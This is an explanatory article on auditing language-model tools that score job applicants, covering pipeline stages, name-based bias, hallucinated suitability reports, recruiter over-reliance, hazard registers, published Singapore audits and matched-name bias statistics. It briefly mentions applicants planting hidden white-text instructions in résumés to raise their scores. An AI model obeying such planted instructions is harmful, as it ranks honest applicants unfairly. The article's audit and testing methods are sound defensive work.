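# Auditing Language-Model Tools That Score Job Applicants for Bias and Hallucination

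## How language models score job applicants

Employers have long used software to sort job applications, at first by searching résumés for keywords. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) dates the arrival of large language models in this work to 2023. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. Given a résumé and a job description, it can score the applicant and write the recruiter a suitability report, which describes how well the applicant fits the job. Recruiters use the scores to decide whose application to open and the reports to decide whom to interview.

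The company that supplies such a tool is its provider, and the employer that uses it is its deployer. Many providers build on a general-purpose model that another company trained. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), who worked with the software and compliance teams of a bank, argue in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that this arrangement can leave the provider short of technical information about its own product. The employer then has even less information for supervising the tool.

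An audit is a planned test of a tool against stated requirements, with evidence that someone else can check. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) treats readiness for use as a property of the whole setup, because changing the prompt or a screening rule can alter the results even when the model stays the same. An audit therefore tests the configured system, which consists of the model, its prompt, screening rules, output format, cutoff and human review step.

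### One application, stage by stage

A hypothetical employer gets 4,000 applications a year for one role, payroll clerk. It requires two years of payroll work and good spreadsheet skills, and prefers applicants with a payroll certificate. Its tool scores every applicant from 0 to 100, and anyone who scores 70 or more goes on the shortlist. One applicant, also hypothetical, uploads a two-page résumé as a PDF.

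In the first stage, parsing, the software extracts structured fields from the résumé, such as past employers, dates, skills and qualifications. Because résumé layouts vary widely, mistakes are easy to make, and they are hard to notice later. Zhao and Wei point out that a misread scan or a rare job title can keep a qualified person from being considered at any later stage. Roy and colleagues note that the text may also contain cues to the applicant's identity, especially their name, and even instructions to the AI that the applicant has planted to get a better result.

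The next step is to match the résumé to the job description. In many pipelines, a model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software then calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. For example, suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the job description is (3, 4), one résumé is (4, 3) and another is (5, 0). Multiplying the job description's numbers by the corresponding numbers for each résumé and adding the products gives 24 for the first résumé and 15 for the second. Each vector has a geometric length of 5, so dividing by 5 × 5 gives similarities of 0.96 and 0.60, and the first résumé is the better match. Real vectors have many more numbers, and a recruiter cannot tell what any one of them represents by looking at it.

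Scoring can use that similarity directly, or, as Punzi and colleagues describe, a language model can make the judgment itself. The model receives a prompt containing the job requirements, the employer's screening rules and the applicant's text. *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) prints a prompt used in a study of candidate-search tools. An OpenAI model received a search query and two professional profiles, with instructions to choose the better match and check whether either person was over- or underqualified. It had to return only the number 1 or 2 and a "very short summary explaining the decision".

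The output format is the form of judgment that the prompt asks for. Roy and colleagues tested six formats, and each leaves the employer with something different to decide.

| Output format | What the model returns | What the employer still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Shortlist or reject | Whether a recruiter must confirm the answer |
| Grade | A category from 1 to 5 | Which grades go through |
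| Score | A number from 0 to 100 | Where to put the cutoff |
| Rubric | Present, absent or unclear, for each qualification | How to combine the entries |
| Comparison of two | The stronger applicant, or a tie | How to turn many comparisons into a shortlist |
| Ranking | An order for four applicants | How far down the order to go |

The invented employer uses the 0–100 score, a real commercial format. *How are candidates scored using the AI-based profile scoring?*, a help page from the personnel software vendor greytHR, describes an overall 0–100 score that combines how well a candidate's skills, experience, qualifications and location fit the job.

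The invented employer shortlists applicants who score 70 or more, but this cutoff is less exact than it looks. Roy and colleagues asked four models for both a score and a yes-or-no answer on the same résumés, then looked for the cutoff at which each model's scores best agreed with its own answers. It was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. A score of 70 therefore has no fixed meaning, and an employer whose provider switches models may get a different shortlist from the same rule. Filters can also reject applicants wrongly. Zhao and Wei give the example of a résumé that doesn't mention the right to work in the country. The correct entry is "unknown", and if the software records "no" instead, the applicant is rejected for leaving out a line.

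For applicants who pass, the model writes the suitability report from the job requirements, the résumé and sometimes other material. The system in *Agentic AI for Human Resources* also uses interview transcripts and feedback from the personnel department, and produces assessment reports, candidate comparisons and ranked recommendations. A safer design ties each statement to its source. According to ZenML's *Building LinkedIn's First Production Agent* (2025), a summary of a talk by LinkedIn engineers, LinkedIn's system reports whether the profile or résumé contains evidence of each required qualification and cites where it appears.

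In the last step, recruiters choose whom to interview. At the invented employer, a person set the cutoff at 70, and 1,072 of the 4,000 applicants (26.8%) reach it. Recruiters read the reports on those 1,072. No one reads the applications or reports of the other 2,928.

This makes the human check lopsided. A recruiter may notice that a shortlisted applicant scored too high, because the report and the résumé are both at hand. Nobody is placed to notice that a rejected applicant scored too low. If the tool had wrongly put only one in fifty of those 2,928 people below the line, about 59 suitable applicants a year would disappear without a recruiter ever opening their files. Zhao and Wei make the general point that errors at an early stage limit what later stages can recover. The LinkedIn engineers put numbers on it, in ZenML's account: two stages that are each right 90% of the time are right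 together only 81% of the time. (The sum assumes that mistakes at one stage have nothing to do with mistakes at the other.)

### Dedicated products and general chatbots

LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant mainly searches for people who might suit a job. It turns a recruiter's description of the role into a list of qualifications and matches them to LinkedIn profiles. According to the recruiting newsletter ERE Weekly, the first customer pilot was in October 2024 and the general release was in September 2025. *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the launch of a second version. In its announcement, LinkedIn described the pressure on employers that such products address, with hiring worldwide down 30% and applications per applicant up 30% compared with the years before the pandemic.

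Greenhouse, which sells software for managing applications, has a feature called Talent Matching that sorts people who have already applied. The hiring team first writes a list of weighted criteria, which Greenhouse calls a calibration. The company recommends keeping to four to six key skills. The tool then categorizes each applicant as a strong, good, partial or limited match, or as "needs manual review" if the AI did not assess them. Recruiters can see the reasons for the category and override it.

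Both companies stress that people make the decisions. Greenhouse states that its tool never advances or rejects anyone automatically, and LinkedIn's vice-president for engineering says in Computer Weekly's *LinkedIn touts agentic AI to slash recruitment time* that the recruiter makes the final call. But recruiters can make these decisions after reading very little. Recruiters using Greenhouse can select many applicants in the table and reject them together, and LinkedIn advertises that its product cuts the number of profiles recruiters review by 62%.

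Some recruiters skip dedicated hiring products, paste a résumé into a general chatbot and ask whether the person is any good. Castleman, Shen and colleagues, in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, cite anecdotal evidence that this happens even where the employer has not approved it. Chatbot use is harder to audit than a dedicated product. Greenhouse can keep old versions of a calibration, with the name of whoever changed it and the date, and employers can export the category and reasoning for an applicant. With a chatbot, the wording of the question may vary between recruiters, or from day to day with the same recruiter, and the employer may have no record of it. The auditor then has no fixed configuration to test and must first find out what recruiters have been typing.

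It is uncertain how many employers use language models to score applicants. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, an article for the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) repeat estimates that as many as 98.4% of the 500 largest US companies use AI in hiring. The estimate for other companies is 51%, with a forecast of 68% by the end of 2025. Castleman and colleagues write that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" use AI to filter and rank applicants. Wilson and Caliskan's figures support the claim that AI is common in hiring, but they cover its use anywhere in the process, and the share of employers that use a language model to score applicants could be much smaller.

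### Three hazards

A hazard is a way the system can go wrong that could hurt someone. Three of them matter most for tools of this kind.

A model can score the same résumé differently when only the name changes. Roy and colleagues put different Indian surnames on the same résumés, some associated with constitutionally protected castes and tribes and some not. One model scored a résumé that lacked two of the required qualifications for an IT job, giving it 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". With a cutoff of 70, only Duraisamy would go through. The researchers picked this pair afterwards because the gap was large, and they found no statistically significant effect of surname group across the whole experiment. The pair therefore doesn't prove bias against a caste, but it does show how far apart two scores for the same qualifications can be.

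A suitability report can contain a hallucination, a statement in the tool's output that the applicant's own material does not support. Suppose the invented applicant for the payroll job wrote "evening course in payroll, 2023", and the report credits the applicant with a payroll certificate. Language models produce likely text, and someone who took a payroll course quite likely has a certificate. Zhao and Wei warn that when models fill in sparse résumés, a plausible guess can turn into false evidence about a person's life. A report can also make the opposite error and omit a certificate that the résumé plainly lists.

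The recruiter can accept both errors. Suppose the hypothetical applicant scored 74, while someone with the same résumé and a different name scored 64. The recruiter reads a confident paragraph about the certificate and offers an interview without opening the résumé, and never considers the applicant who scored 64. This is over-reliance, which means accepting the tool's output when the reviewer should have corrected it. Wilson and Caliskan connect it with automation bias, the tendency to see a machine's decisions as objective and trust them over conflicting judgments from other sources. Experiments on reviewers have found that biased recommendations shift their choices.

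A hazard's impact is what it does to people when it occurs. The impact depends on whom the hazard hurts, how badly, how many people it hurts and whether anyone can undo the harm. The same hazard can have very different impacts. An invented certificate makes little difference to an applicant who would have scored 90 without it. But if it raises someone's score from 68 to 74 and the employer can offer only a limited number of interviews, another applicant may lose a place and never learn why. If the tool overlooks a real certificate, a qualified person can fall below 70, into the group that nobody reviews.

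### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

A scoring tool can be unfair to a group in two ways, and an auditor needs different evidence for each. The first, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, is treating applicants differently because of a trait such as race or sex. For example, a tool might consistently give an application a lower score when the only change is from a man's name to a woman's.

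The other is a neutral rule that hits one group harder. Suppose the invented employer told its tool to deduct points for any gap of more than a year between jobs. The rule applies equally to men and women, but more women would lose points because they more often leave work to look after children. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Swapping names would not reveal it, because a man and a woman with the same gap lose the same number of points. The auditor has to compare the share of each group that gets through, and can use the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, to spot large differences. A rule that produces such a difference may still be justified if the job needs what the rule asks for, but a payroll clerk probably doesn't need an unbroken career.

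Greenhouse commissions audits from an outside firm, Warden AI, which makes the same distinction. It assesses "equality of treatment" by looking at how names, gendered words or hobbies affect an individual's result, and "equality of outcome" by looking at whether some groups get worse results than others.

A fact on a résumé can act as a proxy for a protected trait. Wilson and Caliskan mention an Amazon recruiting tool that discriminated against graduates of all-women's colleges. Such a rule is nominally about education, but nearly everyone it affects is a woman. Greenhouse's software blocks recruiters from adding a protected trait such as gender to the criteria, and warns them if a skill might act as a proxy for one. The warning covers only the criteria that the recruiter enters. If a language model receives the full résumé, the applicant's college, address or hobbies can also affect the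 score, even if none of them is a listed criterion.

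## Setting the scope of an audit and listing the hazards

An audit starts with a written description of the configured system, because the provider's and employer's setup determines what applicant information the tool passes to the model. An applicant's college or hobbies, for example, can change a score only if the model receives them. The next steps are choosing an auditor, searching for hazards at each stage, and compiling a hazard register, a table that lists a test and a pass mark for every hazard.

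### Describing the system

The description for the invented employer takes a page or two. It covers the job (payroll clerk), the model's name and version, the full prompts that produce the score and the report, the screening rules, the 0–100 scale and the cutoff of 70. It also includes which parts of the résumé reach the model, whether the model receives the applicant's name, and what recruiters see on their screens.

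The scope should also state the tool's purpose. *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), guidance from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), advises employers to decide what problem they want to solve and what output they need before they start looking for a tool. If the hypothetical employer later uses the same setup to screen payroll managers, the audit doesn't cover that use.

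Punzi and colleagues provide a long list of questions for this work. Their toolkit, which they built with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, breaks the EU AI Act's technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions. They wrote it for providers, but an auditor can use it as well. Many of the questions concern basic facts, such as which model version the tool uses, whether every applicant gets the same prompt, and what temperature the model runs at. (Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. It affects whether the same résumé gets the same score twice.)

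The questions on scoring are harder, such as which features of an applicant the provider assumes will predict job performance. A provider can answer this with the prompt and with ablation tests, which remove one part of a résumé at a time to see how the score changes. If deleting the hobbies lowered a payroll clerk's score by six points, the auditor would have found an unwritten assumption that hobbies predict job performance.

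Auditors can also ask which patterns in the output the provider treats as warning signs. Punzi and colleagues give the example of a tool that systematically rejects applicants from certain language backgrounds. They also ask how recruiters learn that two scores are too close to separate statistically. At the invented employer, an application that scores 71 is read and one that scores 69 isn't, so recruiters would need to know whether that difference is statistically meaningful.

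The toolkit is more useful for collecting evidence than for judging it. Punzi and colleagues ask providers which thresholds they chose and why, but leave the choice to them, so a provider could answer all 488 questions and still have a poor tool. The toolkit has not yet been evaluated in user studies. Researchers and bank staff drew it up, and Punzi and colleagues list including affected people as future work.

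### When the tool runs on another company's model

The provider doesn't know the answers to some of these questions. Under the AI Act, a company that makes a general-purpose model must give only high-level information to the firms that build on it. As Punzi and colleagues explain, only the authorities receive fuller documentation, including the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. The EU's voluntary code of practice largely follows this division, and model makers can withhold further details as trade secrets. The hiring tool's provider must still show that its product complies with the law.

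The gap also affects applicants who ask the employer for an explanation. A contract could narrow it, since the Act calls for written agreements between model makers and the firms that use their models. But a firm selling hiring software has much less bargaining power than a large AI company, and the standard contract terms that the Act provides for had not appeared when Punzi and colleagues wrote.

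How much this hampers an audit depends on the hazard. An auditor can test whether a different name changes a score by submitting the same application under both names, without seeing the training data. Finding out why the score changes is much harder. The model's maker may also update it without consulting the provider, so the auditor can't assume it will stay the same. At the invented employer, the description should therefore name the exact version tested and put "unknown" wherever the provider has no answer. The employer should also require notice of any model change so that it can repeat the tests.

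### Who tests, and with what access

The employer's staff know the job, but they may have picked the tool and want it to pass. The provider knows the software but has an even stronger interest in a pass. An outside auditor avoids both conflicts, although the client still pays the auditor and may limit which questions the audit can ask.

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a scheme that required outside testers but let each organisation decide which risks mattered most. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), matched 17 organisations that had AI applications with 16 testing firms. The firms had to test the application as well as the underlying model, and the organisers did not seek access to the results. An employer that wants a more independent audit can let the auditor add hazards to the list and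 publish any that the employer refuses to have tested.

Access matters as much as independence. An auditor may have any of the following kinds, alone or together.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Check the description, contracts and earlier test results | Whether the tool behaves as described |
| Outputs from the company | Assess results for test applications that the company ran | Whether the company used the live setup and handed over everything |
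| Direct use | Submit applications, repeat them and follow up odd results | Which stage caused an error |
| Intermediate results | Compare the parsed fields, prompt and score to locate an error | How real applicants and recruiters fare |
| Live records | Examine real scores, rejections and recruiters' decisions | How the tool would treat applicants unlike those who applied |

*Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, a 2026 AI Verify Foundation case study, describes a test that used supplied outputs. The job site JobStreet uses a language model to tell job seekers how well they fit an advertised job. The testing firm, AIDX, wrote synthetic profiles. JobStreet's parent company, SEEK, paired them with real job advertisements, ran the pairs through the system and sent AIDX the results as data files. According to the case study, limited access can make testing less thorough and harder to automate.

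IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines, distinguishes output testing, which treats the application as a black box, from component testing, which examines the parts inside. It recommends component testing particularly when the outputs are unsatisfactory. The hypothetical employer's auditor needs to use the tool directly and to have access to the live records. Without the records, the auditor cannot study the 2,928 people whose applications nobody read.

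### Looking for hazards at each stage

An auditor can start with a general list of AI risks and narrow it down, or start with what matters to the people affected and build up. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) recommends adapting established frameworks to the organisation's own use. IMDA describes both approaches and considers the general list more reassuring when the stakes are high. It considers building up often faster, though the auditor may have to justify the choices later.

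IMDA's general list of five main risks is a good start for hiring, but it leaves out over-reliance, which is a serious omission. The five are hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and adversarial prompts, which try to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. IMDA says meaningful human oversight makes harm less likely, though it warns that a high volume of output can lead to automation bias and decision fatigue. An employer that worked only from the five risks could test the software thoroughly without checking whether its recruiters rely on it too much.

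A safer method is to follow one application through the whole process and ask at each stage what could go wrong, whom it would hurt and who would notice. If the hypothetical payroll applicant's PDF has two columns, for example, the parser might attach the dates of one job to another and turn three years of payroll work into one year. The applicant would then lose points, and no recruiter would see the mistake unless the score still reached 70.

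At the scoring stage, an applicant's name could change the result, or the model could mark down a career gap. An applicant could also hide instructions to the model in white text on a white page, which could push honest applicants down the list. Punzi and colleagues include this trick among their security questions. When the tool writes the report, it could invent a certificate or leave one out, and the recruiter could believe it. In its severity factors, IMDA notes that the people affected by an app may not be its users, such as patients whose doctors use a diagnosis app. Job applicants are in the same position. A recruiter can report that the tool is slow or awkward, but a rejected applicant usually can't know that a parser misread a date.

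### The hazard register

The register turns these worries into tests. Here are four rows for the invented employer, with invented pass marks.

| Hazard | Cause | People affected | Test | Pass mark fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same application gets a different score under another name | The model receives the name and has learned associations with it | Applicants from the lower-scored group, above all those near 70 | Matched-application test | Between groups of names, average scores differ by less than 1 point and the shares reaching 70 by less than 1 percentage point |
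| The report credits an applicant with a qualification that the résumé doesn't support | The model fills a gap with likely text | Better-qualified applicants who lose an interview; the applicant, if the employer finds out later | Check the reports on 300 randomly chosen shortlisted applicants against their résumés | No invented qualifications |
| A suitable applicant scores below 70 and nobody reads the application | A parsing error, a missing answer recorded as "no", or a badly chosen cutoff | The 2,928 rejected applicants | Two recruiters, who can't see the scores, read 300 randomly chosen rejected applications mixed with shortlisted ones | Both recruiters would shortlist no more than 1 of the 300 |
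| A recruiter accepts a mistake in the report | Confident wording, little time, and a résumé that the recruiter needn't open | Applicants whom the report undersells, and those who lose a place to someone it oversells | Put 50 reports with seeded errors among ordinary ones | Recruiters correct at least 45 |

A full register would have more rows, including rows for hidden instructions, the career-gap rule and a change of model. Each row also needs a named person who must act if the tool fails.

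IMDA advises organisations to set pass marks before testing, so that nobody changes them to suit the results. They may revise a mark later if they can justify it, for instance by tightening it when the harm turns out to be worse than expected. For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", a limit at which even rare failures are unacceptable. Where no absolute limit makes sense, it suggests comparing the results with a baseline, such as how well people did the same work before. The invented employer could use such a baseline to set the target in the last row. If its recruiters catch 48 of 50 errors in summaries written by colleagues, a target of 45 is too low for a model's summaries.

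The auditor also needs to justify the sample sizes. If one report in a hundred contained an invented qualification, the chance of drawing 300 reports in a row without one would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. An auditor who finds none in 300 reports can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The rate could still be above zero, and at 1,072 reports a year, a rate of 1% would mean about 11 reports with an invented qualification.

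If one in fifty of the tool's rejections were wrong, a random sample of 300 rejected applicants would include about six who were suitable. The chance of finding at most one would be below 2%, so a tool that bad would almost certainly fail, provided that the recruiters recognised the suitable applicants. Both recruiters have to agree because they will sometimes differ on a borderline applicant, and a good tool could otherwise fail because of one recruiter's taste. At five minutes per application, reviewing the 300 rejections alone would take each recruiter 25 hours.

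### What two published audits tested

Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company, took part in the 2025 Singapore pilot with a tool that scores applicants' answers to an employer's top three interview questions. The tool shows the scores to hiring managers but not to applicants. AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* describes how the testing firm Fairly AI examined the tool for bias, privacy and quality.

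| Risk | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bias by sex, race or both together | Synthetic applicants with different demographics and the same answers | Impact ratio of at least 80% |
| Asking about or inferring age | Legal review of the three questions, and an automatic scan of the summaries and the reasons for scores | Compliance with US, UK and Canadian employment law |
| Scores that don't match the quality of the answer | Sample answers written to be good or bad | Good answers above the mean score, bad answers below it |
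| Scores out of line with another model's | The same answers scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini | Average difference within an "acceptable range" |

Fairly AI also ran the scoring several times, because a language model's output varies, and used statistics to work out how many runs it needed. That was good practice, but some of the pass marks were weak.

Scoring above the mean is a very low bar for a good answer. If the mean were 50, a good answer with 51 and a bad answer with 49 would both pass the test, though a two-point gap would be little use to a hiring manager. With a cutoff of 70, the tool would reject both applicants. Fairly AI took the mean from all the responses, so the bar also depends on which answers are in the test. Adding very bad answers lowers the mean and makes it easier for a good answer to exceed it.

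The 80% threshold for bias is also too loose for this design. An impact ratio compares groups' selection rates. The 80% threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, which people normally apply to real applicants whose qualifications differ. Fairly AI held the answers constant, so a fair tool should produce a ratio close to 100%, apart from chance. A tool that passed 50% of the men and 40% of the women would meet the 80% threshold even though the women had given the same answers as the men.

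The comparison with GPT-4o-mini shows whether the two models agree, but they might agree because they make the same mistakes. The published summary gives no number for the acceptable range.

Fairly AI scanned the tool's summaries for references to age, but the published summary of the audit lists no check for claims that the applicant never made, and no test of whether hiring managers rely too much on the scores. The audit excluded security because the company uses the algorithm internally. That reasoning is doubtful, because applicants write the text that the model reads and could put instructions in their answers. The foundation published no test results, so readers can't tell whether the tool met even the standards that the audit set.

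AI Verify Foundation's 2026 case study *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* covers a wider range of risks. It describes tests of Savos, a product from the recruitment software company impress.ai, by Asenion, a firm formed from Fairly AI and anch.AI. Savos scores résumés and interviews applicants by chat without a human in the loop. Its Talent Lens feature lets recruiters apply their own prompts to résumés and interview transcripts. Savos runs on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and other models through Amazon's cloud service, so the information gap applies here too.

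The testers could reach the interview chatbot only by logging in to a session, and both companies had to help build software to run conversations at scale. They met weekly for four months, and the project took about 100 hours at impress.ai and 120 at Asenion. For the bias tests, Asenion drew on a library of 50,000 synthetic résumés. It also made a set that matched the make-up of Singapore's population, to estimate which groups a bias would affect there and by how much.

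Asenion tested the chatbot with hostile prompts and stopped testing a risk category as soon as one attack succeeded. If none did, it continued until it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was at most 1%, the same standard the invented employer applies to its 300 reports. Stopping at the first failure saves money and is enough to fail a product. But it doesn't show whether the fault occurs once in ten conversations or once in a thousand, which an employer needs to know to estimate how many applicants the fault would hurt.

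The case study treats hallucination as a key risk for the chatbot. For résumé scoring and Talent Lens, AI Verify Foundation describes bias tests that use impact ratios by race, by gender and by the two combined. But Talent Lens also writes summaries to help recruiters decide, and the case study doesn't describe checking those summaries against the applicant's material or testing how much recruiters rely on them. Recruiters can also use Talent Lens to assess qualities such as "cultural fit". Each new prompt creates a new configured system, so passing tests on some prompts doesn't show that other prompts would pass. As with Mind Interview, the foundation gives no test results.

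Checking written claims is feasible, as AIDX showed for JobStreet in *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*. AIDX broke each explanation into separate claims and checked them against the candidate's profile, using 100 synthetic candidates and 900 reworded versions of their profiles. JobStreet writes these explanations for job seekers, but an auditor could check a recruiter's suitability report the same way.

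## Testing for discriminatory scores with matched applications

A matched-application test shows directly whether an application gets a different score under another name, which is the question in the first row of the hazard register. The auditor submits applications that are identical except for one irrelevant trait, usually the name, and compares the scores. Social scientists and government agencies have tested human decision-makers in much the same way for at least fifty years, as Gaebler, Goel and colleagues note in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*.

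### Field experiments on employers

In the best-known experiment, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. *Audits as Evidence* (2019), which reanalyses their data, covers 1,112 openings. Each received four applications, two under Black-sounding names and two under White-sounding names. The callback rate was 3.1 percentage points lower for the Black-sounding names. Callbacks were rare, so this was a large difference: White-sounding names got about 50% more of them, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

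Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) describes how the researchers sent applications in pairs, randomly gave one a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name, and monitored the phone numbers and email addresses for replies. In later papers, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (*Before a Human Reads the Name*, 2026) put the gap in reply rates at 2.1 percentage points, while Gao and colleagues put it at 1.6 after adjusting for employer and occupation.

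The two applications in a pair had different, randomly chosen education and work histories, presumably because an employer would notice receiving the same résumé twice. Over thousands of applications these differences average out, but they add noise. A language model can assess each application in a separate request, with no record of the previous one, so an auditor can send the same application twice and change only the name.

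### Building the pairs and choosing names

Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models with matched applications. They took 6,006 entry-level job postings from US companies and wrote four pairs of profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. The names came from the lists used in the two field experiments. The researchers gave each model one posting and one profile at a time, told it to act as a hiring manager, and asked it to answer yes or no to offering the applicant a phone interview.

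The postings contained only the company, job title, location and date, so the models had no list of requirements to judge the profiles against. An audit of a working tool should be more realistic. At the invented employer, the auditor would use the tool's own prompt, the payroll clerk's job description and résumés like those the employer receives, including many that score close to 70.

Auditors need to choose names carefully because, as Keita and colleagues point out, a name can suggest education, income or citizenship as well as race or sex. If an audit uses only a few names per group, a difference between groups might reflect those particular names. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each group. Wilson and Caliskan varied only the first name and gave every applicant the surname Williams, which Black and White Americans are about equally likely to have.

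The auditor should also check that the model connects the names with the intended groups. Otherwise, a finding of no difference could mean that the model did not infer race or sex from the names. Gaebler and colleagues chose names from North Carolina's voter records, using a statistical model to find those most strongly associated with each combination of race and sex. They then asked the language models to state each applicant's race and sex. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group.

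A matched-application test should compare one group's name with another's, rather than with the original résumé, because altering a résumé can itself lower the score. In *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025), the model Llama 3.3 70B gave the original résumés an average of 4.76, versions with White markers 4.46, and versions with Asian markers 4.40. The Asian versions scored 0.36 below the originals but only 0.06 below the White versions, so most of the drop came with altering the résumé at all.

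### Calculating the gap

When both applications in a pair get the same answer, the pair adds nothing to the gap. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White name got a yes, *c* the number in which only the Black name did, and *n* the total number of pairs. Then:

gap in percentage points = 100 × (b − c) / n

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, favoured the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. The gap is 100 × 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 points in favour of White names.

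McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the uneven split. If names made no difference, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the 1,396 disagreements would split into about 698 each way. The test statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The test statistic here is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so chance is not a plausible explanation for 186.

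The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but here four pairs shared each job posting. To allow for that, Gao and colleagues drew 6,006 postings at random from their set, with repeats, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and 95% of the results lay between 1.82 and 2.43 points. An auditor who runs one payroll résumé under fifty pairs of names has the same problem and needs both a similar correction and more résumés.

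The importance of a 2.12-point gap in acceptance rates depends on how many applicants are accepted. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of the profiles, so the impact ratio was about 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold. But the model rejected profiles with Black names about a quarter more often than those with White names, so the gap looks worse when measured by rejections.

### How many pairs an audit needs

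The smaller the gap, the more pairs it takes to find it. A test's power is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, a good approximation is:

pairs needed = 7.85 × d / g²

Here *d* is the share of pairs that disagree and *g* is the gap, both written as fractions. If 5.8% of pairs disagree, as they did for GPT-3.5-turbo, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 1,140 pairs. Detecting a 0.4-point gap takes about 28,500, more than Gao and colleagues had. A vendor that reports "no bias" after testing 100 pairs has provided almost no evidence, because a true gap of 2 points would produce only about four disagreements in one direction and two in the other.

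The invented employer passes a tool if the shares of White-named and Black-named applications reaching 70 differ by less than 1 percentage point. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting a 1-point gap takes about 4,550 pairs. Suppose the auditor runs that many and 264 disagree, 150 in favour of White names and 114 in favour of Black names. The gap is 0.79 points, which is under the limit, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 1.49 points, so the true gap could easily be over it. The employer should therefore specify beforehand that the whole interval has to lie within 1 point of zero. Under that rule, the tool would fail or the employer would have to test more pairs.

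Because the tool gives scores, the auditor should also measure the average score difference within pairs. This captures effects that don't change whether an applicant passes, such as a name that lowers a score from 95 to 85 when both scores pass. But the average difference can be small even when the effect at the cutoff is larger, so the register has a pass mark for each of these two measures.

### Results for fourteen models

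Positive gaps in the table favour White or male names, and negative gaps favour Black or female names. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Gao and colleagues used 48,048 pairs per model to compare male and female names.

| Model | Release | White minus Black, points | Male minus female, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) | +1.92 (+1.71 to +2.13) |
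| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 (−2.04 to −1.65) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 (−1.18 to −0.52) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) | −0.53 (−0.72 to −0.34) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.29 to +0.22) |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) | −0.68 (−0.93 to −0.43) |
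| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 (−2.41 to −1.82) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 (−0.59 to −0.23) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | No result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 (−0.85 to −0.42) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | +0.11 (−0.14 to +0.35) |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 (−0.34 to −0.03) |
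| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 (−0.91 to −0.43) |

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model that clearly favoured White names and the only one that clearly favoured men. Of the thirteen models from 2024 on, nine favoured Black names by a margin whose interval excludes zero. Two of those results, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are weak. Testing fourteen models may well produce a significant result or two by luck, and these two gaps are no longer significant under a stricter threshold that allows for this. Ten of the twelve newer models with results for sex favoured women.

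Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, 5.80 percentage points in favour of women. Its answer was yes for only 25% of profiles, or roughly 22% of the men and 28% of the women. The impact ratio for men and women with the same qualifications was therefore about 0.79, just below the four-fifths mark.

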